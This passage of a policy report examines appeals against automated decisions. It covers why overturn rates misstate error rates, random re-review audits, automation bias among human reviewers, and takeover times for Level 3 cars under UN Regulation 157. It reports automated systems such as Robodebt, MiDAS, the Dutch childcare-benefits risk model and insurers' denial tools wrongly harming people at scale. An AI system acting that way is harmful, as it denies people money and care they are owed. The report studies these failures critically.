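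In its 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the €10 phone contract, the court said that people need to understand how a company used their data so that they can contest the result. It suggested that a company might explain this by telling them how far different data would have changed the outcome. This approach suits the housing office, which can rerun model 4.2 with an income of €850 and tell the woman what she would have scored.

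Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system, so it would still apply if a caseworker simply clicked to approve the system's output. But it offers only an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. It is also unclear when people can start relying on it, because Article 86 applies to the same category of systems as the postponed high-risk duties but is in a different chapter of the Act.

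Britain, by contrast, loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically as long as they provide safeguards. The Act kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The safeguards resemble the GDPR's and apply when no person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

California's rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's Act. According to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), businesses must tell people before using a covered system and let them opt out, with some exceptions, including one for businesses that offer a human appeal. The rules don't apply if a person who can interpret the output actually analyses it, along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Zweifel-Keegan calls this a relatively high bar for coverage and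 contrasts it with Colorado's wording, which includes tools that merely guide or assist a decision.

The Digital Services Act has the most developed outside appeal of the six. A person whose post or account a platform has restricted gets a statement of reasons and at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The person can also go to a certified dispute body, usually free or for a small fee, and the platform normally pays the body's charges. If the person wins, the platform must refund any fee they paid. The body's ruling doesn't bind the platform, so a housing scheme that copied this appeal should make the ruling binding.

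### Designing for challenge, alone or together

Legal scholars and designers have argued for some years that an appeal can't simply be added to a finished system. In *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019), Marco Almada treats the GDPR's right to human intervention as a requirement for how the system is designed, an approach he calls contestability by design. The housing office's record of income sources is an example, since even the best appeal form would be of little use without it.

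*Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, draws on earlier research to set out five features of a contestable system and six practices for the people who build it. The features include explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let affected people or outsiders scrutinise the system. The practices include quality checks after launch and oversight by third parties. The paper offers a framework and does not test whether systems with these features make better decisions. But it usefully widens the idea of a challenge beyond one person disputing one result, to include many people disputing how the system works.

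In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should give individuals a right of challenge in addition to general regulation of AI. They classify existing schemes by whether they set detailed procedural rules or broad standards, and by whether they establish what a person is entitled to or only provide a procedure. Colorado's draft sets out a detailed procedure but few entitlements. The tenant can make the landlord review the decision, but the draft doesn't entitle a tenant with a clean record to a new lease. The woman in the housing case has a stronger position, because benefits law determines whether she should get the money.

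An individual appeal suits a personal error such as the mistaken wages, but it is a poor way to challenge the new threshold. The threshold affected 200 people in its first ten days. They don't know about each other, so each would have to discover the change and argue separately that it is unfair. The reviewer might then help one of them and leave the other 199 cases unchanged.

In 2020, a group of civil society organisations won a joint legal challenge to SyRI, a system the Dutch government had used to combine personal data and flag people for possible benefits fraud. The law did not require officials to tell people that the system had flagged them, so few could have brought a case about their own treatment. A court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, partly because outsiders could not adequately check how the system worked.

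In a joint challenge, the people who turn up to object may not speak for everyone the system affects. This concern emerged in *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), for which Alfrink and colleagues interviewed 17 civil servants about a fictional car that photographs city streets for the council. In the housing office, tenants' groups might want a lower threshold, while people waiting for other help might prefer that the city spend the money on them. The city should let a recognised group challenge a rule on behalf of everyone it affects, leave the elected council to settle the policy, and automatically reopen old cases if the rule changes.

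### Cost, gaming, secrets and opaque models

The most serious practical objection is that reviews take too much staff time. If a full review takes four hours and 2,000 people appeal each year, the housing office needs 8,000 hours, or a quarter of its caseworkers' time. CCIA's *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that extending the right to review to trivial matters such as shift changes would crowd out people who had lost a job. That is a good reason to limit the right to important decisions, as the Senate's version of the Act does by excluding routine scheduling and other low-stakes matters, but a much weaker reason to deny reviews to people refused housing benefit. The office can also save time by first correcting simple factual errors, since many of those cases may not need a four-hour review. Crenshaw asks the state to publish an estimate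 of what the rules will cost businesses, which seems reasonable, though the estimate should also include the losses to people who are wrongly refused.

Explanations could also help people cheat. Crenshaw argues that businesses should not have to disclose final scores, because someone could use them to reverse-engineer a model or commit fraud. One applicant's score reveals very little, but a company that collected thousands might learn a good deal. The risk also depends on what people can fake. An applicant who learns that income matters, which is already stated in the law, can't easily alter her employer's entry in the wage register. Where inputs are easy to fake, the office should verify them, because keeping explanations secret would also harm honest applicants.

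Trade secrets raise a similar problem, and the Act allows companies to withhold them if they tell the person they are doing so. The August draft also requires a developer that withholds information from its customers to cite its legal grounds and explain enough in some other way. The woman needs her own figures and their sources, which are rarely secret, rather than the model's code or weights. Crenshaw would let companies name only categories of sources, such as "public records", partly because tracing every source through a chain of suppliers may be impossible. But "public records" wouldn't help her, whereas the name of an employer she had never heard of would show her the error at once. If a company can't trace a figure, it should stop relying on it once she disputes it.

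Finally, some models are so complicated that even their developers can't fully explain a particular output. Under the August draft, a company breaks the rules if it cannot accurately explain the main reasons for a decision. A strict reading might keep some accurate models out of use. A model can also produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the result. But a reviewer doesn't have to understand the model to decide whether the woman qualifies for housing benefit, because the payslip, the household and the benefit rules are enough. If they show that she qualifies, the office should pay her even if no one can explain why the software gave her 43.

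## Checking whether appeals correct wrong decisions

If the woman wins her appeal, the office will have corrected one of the 1,000 wrong refusals it makes in a year. The city council will want to know about the other 999, so it needs the error rate, which is the share of all refusals that are wrong. It is most likely to get the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse, because the office can calculate that from records it already has. The overturn rate is a very poor guide to the error rate.

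### Why 28% can mean 5%

Of the office's 20,000 refusals, 1,000 are wrong, a true error rate of 5%. Suppose 10% of the people wrongly refused appeal, along with 1% of the 19,000 rightly refused. That makes 290 appeals, 100 from the first group and 190 from the second. Suppose also that reviewers uphold every correct refusal and reverse 80% of the wrong ones that are appealed.

The reviewers then reverse 80 decisions, which is 28% of appeals. Twenty people lose appeals they should have won, and another 900 who were wrongly refused never appeal, so 920 wrong refusals stand. A councillor may take the 28% to mean that more than a quarter of refusals are wrong. A manager may reply that reviewers reversed only 80 of 20,000 refusals, or 0.4%. Both percentages are calculated correctly, but neither is close to the actual error rate of 5%.

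In symbols, let *e* be the error rate, *w* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, *r* the share of rightly refused people who appeal, and *c* the share of wrong refusals that reviewers catch. Then:

overturn rate = (*e* × *w* × *c*) / (*e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *r*)

The office can't calculate *e* from the overturn rate, because it would need to know how many of the wrongly refused people appealed, and it doesn't know who was wrongly refused. In the table, the error rate is 5% in every row.

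| What changes | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Errors left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 290 | 80 | 28% | 920 |
| Clearer letters: 30% of the wrongly refused appeal | 490 | 240 | 49% | 760 |
| A rumour that appeals are easy to win: 5% of the rightly refused appeal | 1,050 | 80 | 8% | 920 |
| Timid reviewers: they catch only 20% of wrong refusals | 290 | 20 | 7% | 980 |

Clearer letters lead to the most corrected errors and also to the worst-looking overturn rate. A city that told its managers to lower that rate would be rewarding vague letters and reviewers who are reluctant to overturn decisions.

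### Deciding 400 refusals again

A better method is to pick refusals at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and decide each one afresh. If 5% of refusals are wrong, the office should find about 20 in a sample of 400. The standard error of a share *p* in a sample of *n* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 1.1 percentage points. Doubling that gives the usual 95% margin of about two points, so an estimate of 5% would mean between 3% and 7%, or roughly 600 to 1,400 wrong refusals a year. To halve the margin, the office would have to check 1,600 cases.

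At four hours each, 400 cases would take 1,600 hours, a year's work for one of the twenty caseworkers. The council would learn how often appeals correct wrong refusals. If about 1,000 refusals are wrong and appeals correct 80 of them, that is about 8%.

The reviewer should not see the score, the original outcome or the first caseworker's reason. The pile should include some approvals, so that the reviewer can't assume every case is a refusal and the office also learns how often it pays people who don't qualify. Above all, the reviewer has to go back to the evidence, telephoning the applicant if necessary, because replaying the decision would repeat a mistake like the one about the woman's wages. If reviewers miss a fifth of the wrong refusals in the sample, they will find 16 of the 20 and report an error rate of 4%.

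Random samples are good for measuring errors but can easily miss rare ones. A sample of 400 contains only 2% of refusals, so a fault that affected 50 people would have a 36% chance of not appearing in it. The office therefore still needs to search its log for known warning signs.

The inspector general of the US health department has done something similar with the private health insurers that run Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public insurance for older and disabled people. The government pays these insurers a fixed sum for each patient, so, like the city, they save money when they refuse to cover care. Doctors must get an insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before giving many treatments.

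HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reviewed 247 qualifying denials from a random sample of 250, all issued by 15 of the largest insurers during one week in June 2019. Coding experts compared each request with Medicare's rules, and doctors read the medical records where the answer depended on medical need. An estimated 13.3% of the denied requests had met the rules, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. Within three months, insurers had reversed mistaken denials amounting to 2.8% of all denials, so roughly four in five of the mistaken denials still stood.

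Earlier work by the same office found that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. That figure covers different years and includes denials of payment, but no one could have estimated the 13% figure from it.

The 13% may be too low, because one doctor could confirm a denial alone, while a panel of three had to agree before the investigators counted a treatment as medically necessary. It is also unclear what counts as an error. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's own rules contain no such limit, but the agency that runs Medicare had not made clear whether insurers could add one. The housing office would face the same difficulty with the people it refused under its new threshold, so somebody has to settle which rule reviewers should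 apply before they can count errors.

### Three and a half million denials nobody appealed

KFF, a health policy research group, provides much more recent figures than the 2019 sample in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reviewed on appeal. Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 denials, and nobody appealed more than 3.6 million others.

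KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a 2025 denial rate of 12% for non-urgent requests and an overturn rate of 67%. The newer figures cover only the largest insurers, and KFF weighted them by enrolment, so they do not show that insurers had become stricter. New federal rules require insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals may have rejected hundreds or received none.

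HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for care in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of those appeals.

So insurers reversed about 17% of all these denials, upheld about 1%, and never reviewed the remaining 82% again. Even if every reversal corrected an error and every upheld denial was right, the error rate could be anything from 17% to 99%. The inspector general was right to conclude only that insurers initially denied some patients care they needed, and that the denials nobody appealed are a cause for concern.

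Some reversals may not correct an error. A doctor may have sent in a document that was missing from the original request. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another reason. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to give in to the people who make them.

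Lawyers have already treated an overturn rate as an error rate. Since November 2023, patients have been suing UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, over an algorithm it allegedly used to deny rehabilitation care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* quotes their allegation that the company knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate. They based that number on the share of denials reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth has said that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions, and the patients' allegation is unproven. The inspector general did find that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed nursing-facility denials issued by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processed half of all the requests. That finding is a good reason to draw a random sample of naviHealth's denials, but not a substitute for doing so.

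### Rulings on posts that nobody saw

Online platforms handle far more appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds 17.7 million reversals among 45.3 million complaints, or 39.1%.

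The reversal rate seems a weaker measure of error than Maynard suggests in calling it the closest thing the law provides to a self-graded error rate. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints and the shopping site SHEIN in 93.5%, but the gap could reflect who complains as much as who makes mistakes. In the same six months, YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints, which may mean that it gets a great many weak complaints or that it is unusually hard on people who complain.

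Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven independent dispute bodies that hear further appeals. They worry that making the platform pay regardless of the outcome rewards these bodies for handling many cases rather than handling them well, and they want researchers to study this.

The Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Maynard counted 7,770 decisions in the second half, of which 85.5% went against the platforms. The way the bodies count probably explains more of the increase than any decline in moderation.

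Every dispute body should report default rulings separately from decisions based on evidence, as Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) does. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre made 10,285 decisions. It saw the disputed content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them, or 59%. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Counting these defaults as reversals would raise the overturn rate to 88%. A default is a reasonable penalty for a platform that won't cooperate, but it doesn't show whether the post broke the rules. Missing evidence affected disputes over suspended accounts most. The Centre accepted more than 5,000 of these but could examine the evidence in fewer than 150, and it overturned about a third of those.

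A ruling may also change nothing, because platforms don't have to follow it. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in nearly 90% of cases TikTok ended up handling the content as one dispute body, User Rights, had recommended. The rate at Meta's platforms was about 13%. Its authors work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, also concludes that the system's effectiveness depends partly on good-faith cooperation. The Commission has since begun a wider evaluation of the Act, expected by November 2027 according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

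The housing office controls its own payments, so it has less excuse. It should report how many successful appellants have received their money and how long they waited.

### Looking for the same mistake elsewhere

One payment denial in the 2019 Medicare sample was of a $108 claim for physical therapy. The insurer's software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for the provider, so the provider appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer noticed the error only when the inspector general asked for the file. It then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

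An appeal should set off the same kind of search. Once a reviewer confirms that the wages were another woman's, the office should find every refusal that relied on the same kind of match and decide those cases again without waiting for anyone to complain. Somebody has to be responsible for this, because the reviewer who corrected the first case will have moved on to the next appeal.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm an office can do when it corrects wrong decisions only for people who appeal. From 2015, the government compared benefit recipients' annual income, taken from tax records, with what they had reported each fortnight. When it didn't have a person's actual fortnightly earnings, it spread their annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging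 gave him A$1,000 in every fortnight, so he appeared to have under-reported his income and to owe money back. People in his position had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department didn't challenge the ruling in the tribunal's higher division, which published its decisions. People who won at the tribunal had identified a fault that affected everyone else whose debt was based on averaging, but the department kept averaging until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

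In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, the appeals themselves failed. For years the tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. It also treated many parents as fraudsters. A risk model selected applications for checking based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and staff who checked the high-risk cases weren't told why the model had selected those cases.

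Parents did appeal, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, and later admitted that it had done so for too long. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. A low overturn rate in those years would not have shown that the decisions were right, and checking a random sample would have helped little if reviewers had applied the same rule. The housing office's auditor, like its reviewers, should therefore be free to question the rule itself.

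### Was anyone looking?

Michigan is a rare case where decisions that software made alone can be compared with decisions that involved people. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which searched for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records. It sent questionnaires to the people it flagged, often through online accounts they no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

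The agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015. In an early batch of 22,427 cases decided by computer alone, 93% of the findings were wrong, and this is the best-known figure. In the full review, 85% of about 40,000 computer-only findings were wrong, compared with 44% of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. Staff may have handled clearer cases, so the comparison doesn't show that their involvement reduced errors. Even if it did halve the error rate, nearly half of the fraud findings involving staff were still wrong.

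Uber and its regulator disagree about how much people were involved in deactivating drivers' accounts. In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million for deactivating accounts automatically. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had received the original complaint in 2020 from a human rights association representing more than 170 drivers. The CNIL reports that the Dutch authority found no human involvement when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings.

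Uber disputes much of this and plans to appeal. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports Uber's claims that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it has never automated permanent deactivations, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason, so it leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator fined Uber for how it made decisions, and the fine doesn't establish how many were wrong. Drivers lose fares during even a brief mistaken suspension, and may not recover them by winning a dispute later.

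### How well do reviewers catch software errors?

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the important events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events.

Experience helps reviewers catch wrong AI ratings, but even experienced reviewers miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was correct, the least experienced group got about 80% of cases right. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got 20% right and the most experienced group got only 46%.

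Training people about AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with a chatbot's advice. Doctors given some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73%, while those given only sound advice scored 85%. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, but the result is more about the doctors than the chatbot because the researchers planted the errors. A better system could even lead its users to check its advice less carefully.

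In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight then does harm by reassuring the public about a faulty system and moving the blame to front-line staff. He recommended that lawmakers require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the algorithm.

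The best evidence against a sweeping version of this argument comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made a screening tool show staff some wrong risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were more likely to override the tool when its score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

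Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc also found less deference than they had expected. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments they ran in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare-benefits affair. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because people can defer too much to both.

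Newer work further supports Green on discrimination. In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a broader review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

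The studies suggest that Green is right to demand evidence, but that oversight can work when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't. The Allegheny staff had such information, but the caseworker who confirmed the March refusal never opened the register entry. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the design made them think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice. People also liked these designs least, so a manager who chooses software by caseworkers' preferences may pick the wrong version.

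The housing office can measure its own reviewers by mixing old refusals that it knows to be wrong into their work, with the outcome hidden and the letters blocked. If they catch 80 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably within about eight percentage points of 80%. The planted cases may also keep reviewers more alert, because people tend to overlook what they seldom see, and only one in twenty of the office's refusals is wrong. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

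## How much time a person needs to take over, and what happens if nobody does

A reviewer at the housing office can spend four hours on an appeal, but a driver taking over from a car's software may have ten seconds, perhaps after watching a film for half an hour. Researchers have timed this kind of handoff more often than any other, so road vehicles provide the best evidence on how long people need and what a system should do if nobody responds.

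SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the software does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. The driver can look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the software can bring the car to a safe stop without help, but it works only in the places and conditions it was designed for. Driverless taxis are Level 4. A Level 5 car would work anywhere a person can drive.

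Takeover requests matter most at SAE Level 3. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's version of the SAE levels, calls the person in the car a "fallback-ready user", who must respond to a request "in a timely manner". California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.8* (2025) adds that this person must be in the driver's seat and able to operate the vehicle. Neither definition specifies how many seconds the person has to respond.

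### From the warning to stable control

Suppose a man is watching a film in a Level 3 car when roadworks close his lane. The car's sensors detect the cones, but the software can't deal with them, so the car sounds a warning. He looks up, then puts his hands on the wheel, but he still has to work out that his lane is ending, that a lorry is beside him and that there is a gap behind it. Then he steers into the gap and steadies the car. These steps can overlap, and he may well grip the wheel before he understands why.

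Studies differ on which step ends the takeover. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The review rejects the return of the hands to the wheel as the end point because it takes about as long in an easy situation as in a hard one, probably because it is a reflex.

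The time budget is the time from the request until the car would reach the cones at its current speed. If the budget is seven seconds and the man takes three to start steering, he has four left to change lanes. Liang and colleagues call those four seconds the takeover buffer.

Takeover quality is how well the driver handles the car while taking over. Researchers measure how hard the driver brakes, how sharply they steer and how close the car comes to a collision, and often ask how safe the driver felt. Drivers can take over quickly and still do it badly. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), drivers took over in 2.07 seconds on average when they had three seconds, and in 3.47 seconds when they had eleven. The extra time let them look before they acted. A carmaker that judged its warnings by takeover time alone could therefore choose one that frightens drivers into acting before they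 look.

A single measure of quality can mislead too. A driver who brakes as hard as possible will score well on distance from the cones, but the lorry driver behind may not stop in time.

### What the studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, was the standard reference for years. It collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Each figure was an average for a group of drivers, so individual drivers must have varied even more.

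Takeover times seem to be shorter in real cars than in simulators. Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from their data. The review treats this as a sign that simulators and real cars differ, but these were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how someone watching a film would respond.

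The review found no single takeover time that holds in every situation. It lists 23 factors that affect it, including traffic, tiredness and what the driver was doing beforehand. In one study, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. The effect of age differs between studies. The same study found no significant difference between young and old drivers, while another found that older people who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger ones.

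The recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, but they may be too short. In eight of the eleven studies that the review tabulates, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested, or a longer one. An experiment that compares four seconds with seven can show that seven is better without showing that it is enough.

If a very long time budget means the warning comes well before the driver can see a reason for it, though, the driver may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore hypothesize that results improve as the budget grows, level off, and then get slightly worse, but they do not put numbers on this curve.

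### Giving slower drivers more time

A car could also predict how long its driver will need and time the warning to suit. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested the basis for this in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, using a stationary simulator and 57 people. Each person took over nine times on a motorway at 100 km/h, in three traffic densities and with three versions of a memory task. The warning always came seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash ahead.

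None of the participants hit anything, but they generally wanted more than seven seconds. They braked least and felt safest when they had a buffer of five or six seconds. The researchers propose adding 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if it is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver who needs two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one who needs five would get 10.3. This rule matched the participants' stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, reducing the average error by 13%.

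The evidence that a longer buffer improves driving is limited because everyone had seven seconds, so only people who took over in one second had a six-second buffer. They may have driven better because they were quick or the situation was easy, rather than because they had more time left. The participants also never drove with an adaptive time budget, so nobody yet knows whether one would help them.

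Simulator studies probably make people look more prepared than they would be on the road. The participants in Delft had ten minutes of practice and knew a warning would come, and it came within a minute of the software taking over. A car owner might drive for months before the first warning and be half asleep when it comes. People in a simulator also know a crash won't hurt them, which could make them calmer or more careless.

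### Why the average is the wrong figure

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds. Whether ten seconds is enough time to take over depends mostly on the slowest drivers, because most people respond fairly quickly but a few take far longer.

Suppose 1,000 drivers get a warning. 900 take over in two seconds, 90 take seven seconds, and ten, who have dozed off or are reaching for something on the back seat, take 25 seconds. The average is 2.68 seconds, close to the meta-analysis average. A car that allowed only 2.68 seconds would give 100 of the 1,000 drivers too little time.

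A ten-second budget is much better but still too short for some drivers. The 90 slower drivers have three seconds left to change lanes, and one study in the review found that drivers needed at least four to keep collisions below the study's chosen limit. The last ten would still be 15 seconds from touching the controls when they reached the cones. At that rate, a fleet whose cars issue a million requests a year would have 10,000 such cases annually.

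The designer should therefore decide how slow a driver the car should wait for, perhaps the slowest in a hundred or in a thousand, and add the time that driver needs to complete the manoeuvre. Measuring how long such slow drivers take requires a lot of data. The 57 people in the simulator made 513 takeovers in total, and a delay that happens once in 1,000 takeovers has only about a 40% chance of appearing in that many. No amount of time is enough for a driver who has had a stroke, so the car also needs a fallback for when nobody takes over.

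### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that drive themselves on motorways and similar roads, where a barrier separates the two directions and pedestrians and cyclists are banned. The original version took effect in January 2021 and limited the software to 60 km/h. The January 2023 version raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and the fallback a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The table shows a car travelling at a steady 130 km/h whose driver never responds.

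| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a warning, with a sound or vibration; stops any film on its own screens | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and includes vibration | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a stop, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

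The regulation requires manufacturers to aim for braking no harder than 4 m/s², except briefly to get the driver's attention or after a severe failure. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. Once it has stopped, it may not move again without manual input, and the driver can't switch the automation back on until the engine restarts.

Under the regulation, the car must keep driving safely after the request, and it normally may not start to stop until ten seconds have passed. In the simulator, by contrast, the driver's time ran out when the car reached the obstacle. For a problem known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough that it can stop before getting there, even if the driver does nothing. If something unexpected appears, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure it may begin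 to stop immediately, and if a collision is imminent it must brake or swerve by itself.

The car also has to check beforehand that somebody could take over. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt. It must also monitor the driver for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it hasn't detected two in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

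Before a transition demand can end, the software must confirm that the driver is attentive as well as holding the wheel, for example by detecting that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors. This is a sensible precaution against a driver grabbing the wheel by reflex, but a driver can look straight at a row of cones without having worked out what to do about them.

### The regulation of June 2026

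The UN's new regulation on automated driving, No. 185, is not yet in force. It covers more than motorway cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, includes buses and lorries in its scope. One of the leaders of the drafting group told the UN forum that the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring on the road. According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, the vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

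*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the matching global rules by the security company AUTOCRYPT, says the rules divide automated driving into two types. One is designed to work without a fallback user. The other needs a fallback user, and the software must verify that this person is ready before it hands over control. If the fallback user is missing or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

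According to draft UNECE guidance, the regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it should do so or where it should end up. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be stationary with its parking brake on. It might be in its lane, on the hard shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

That flexibility is reasonable, because the best place to stop depends on the road and on what has gone wrong. But it makes reports of bad stops more important, and the reporting rules may not cover them. In April 2026, SAE told UNECE that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that had stopped in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, the drafters changed some of the fallback and recording requirements before June, but its summary doesn't mention this gap.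 They also put off explaining how the fallback should differ between vehicles with and without a fallback user, and UNECE recorded that the drafting group had not fully explored the question.

### When there is no driver

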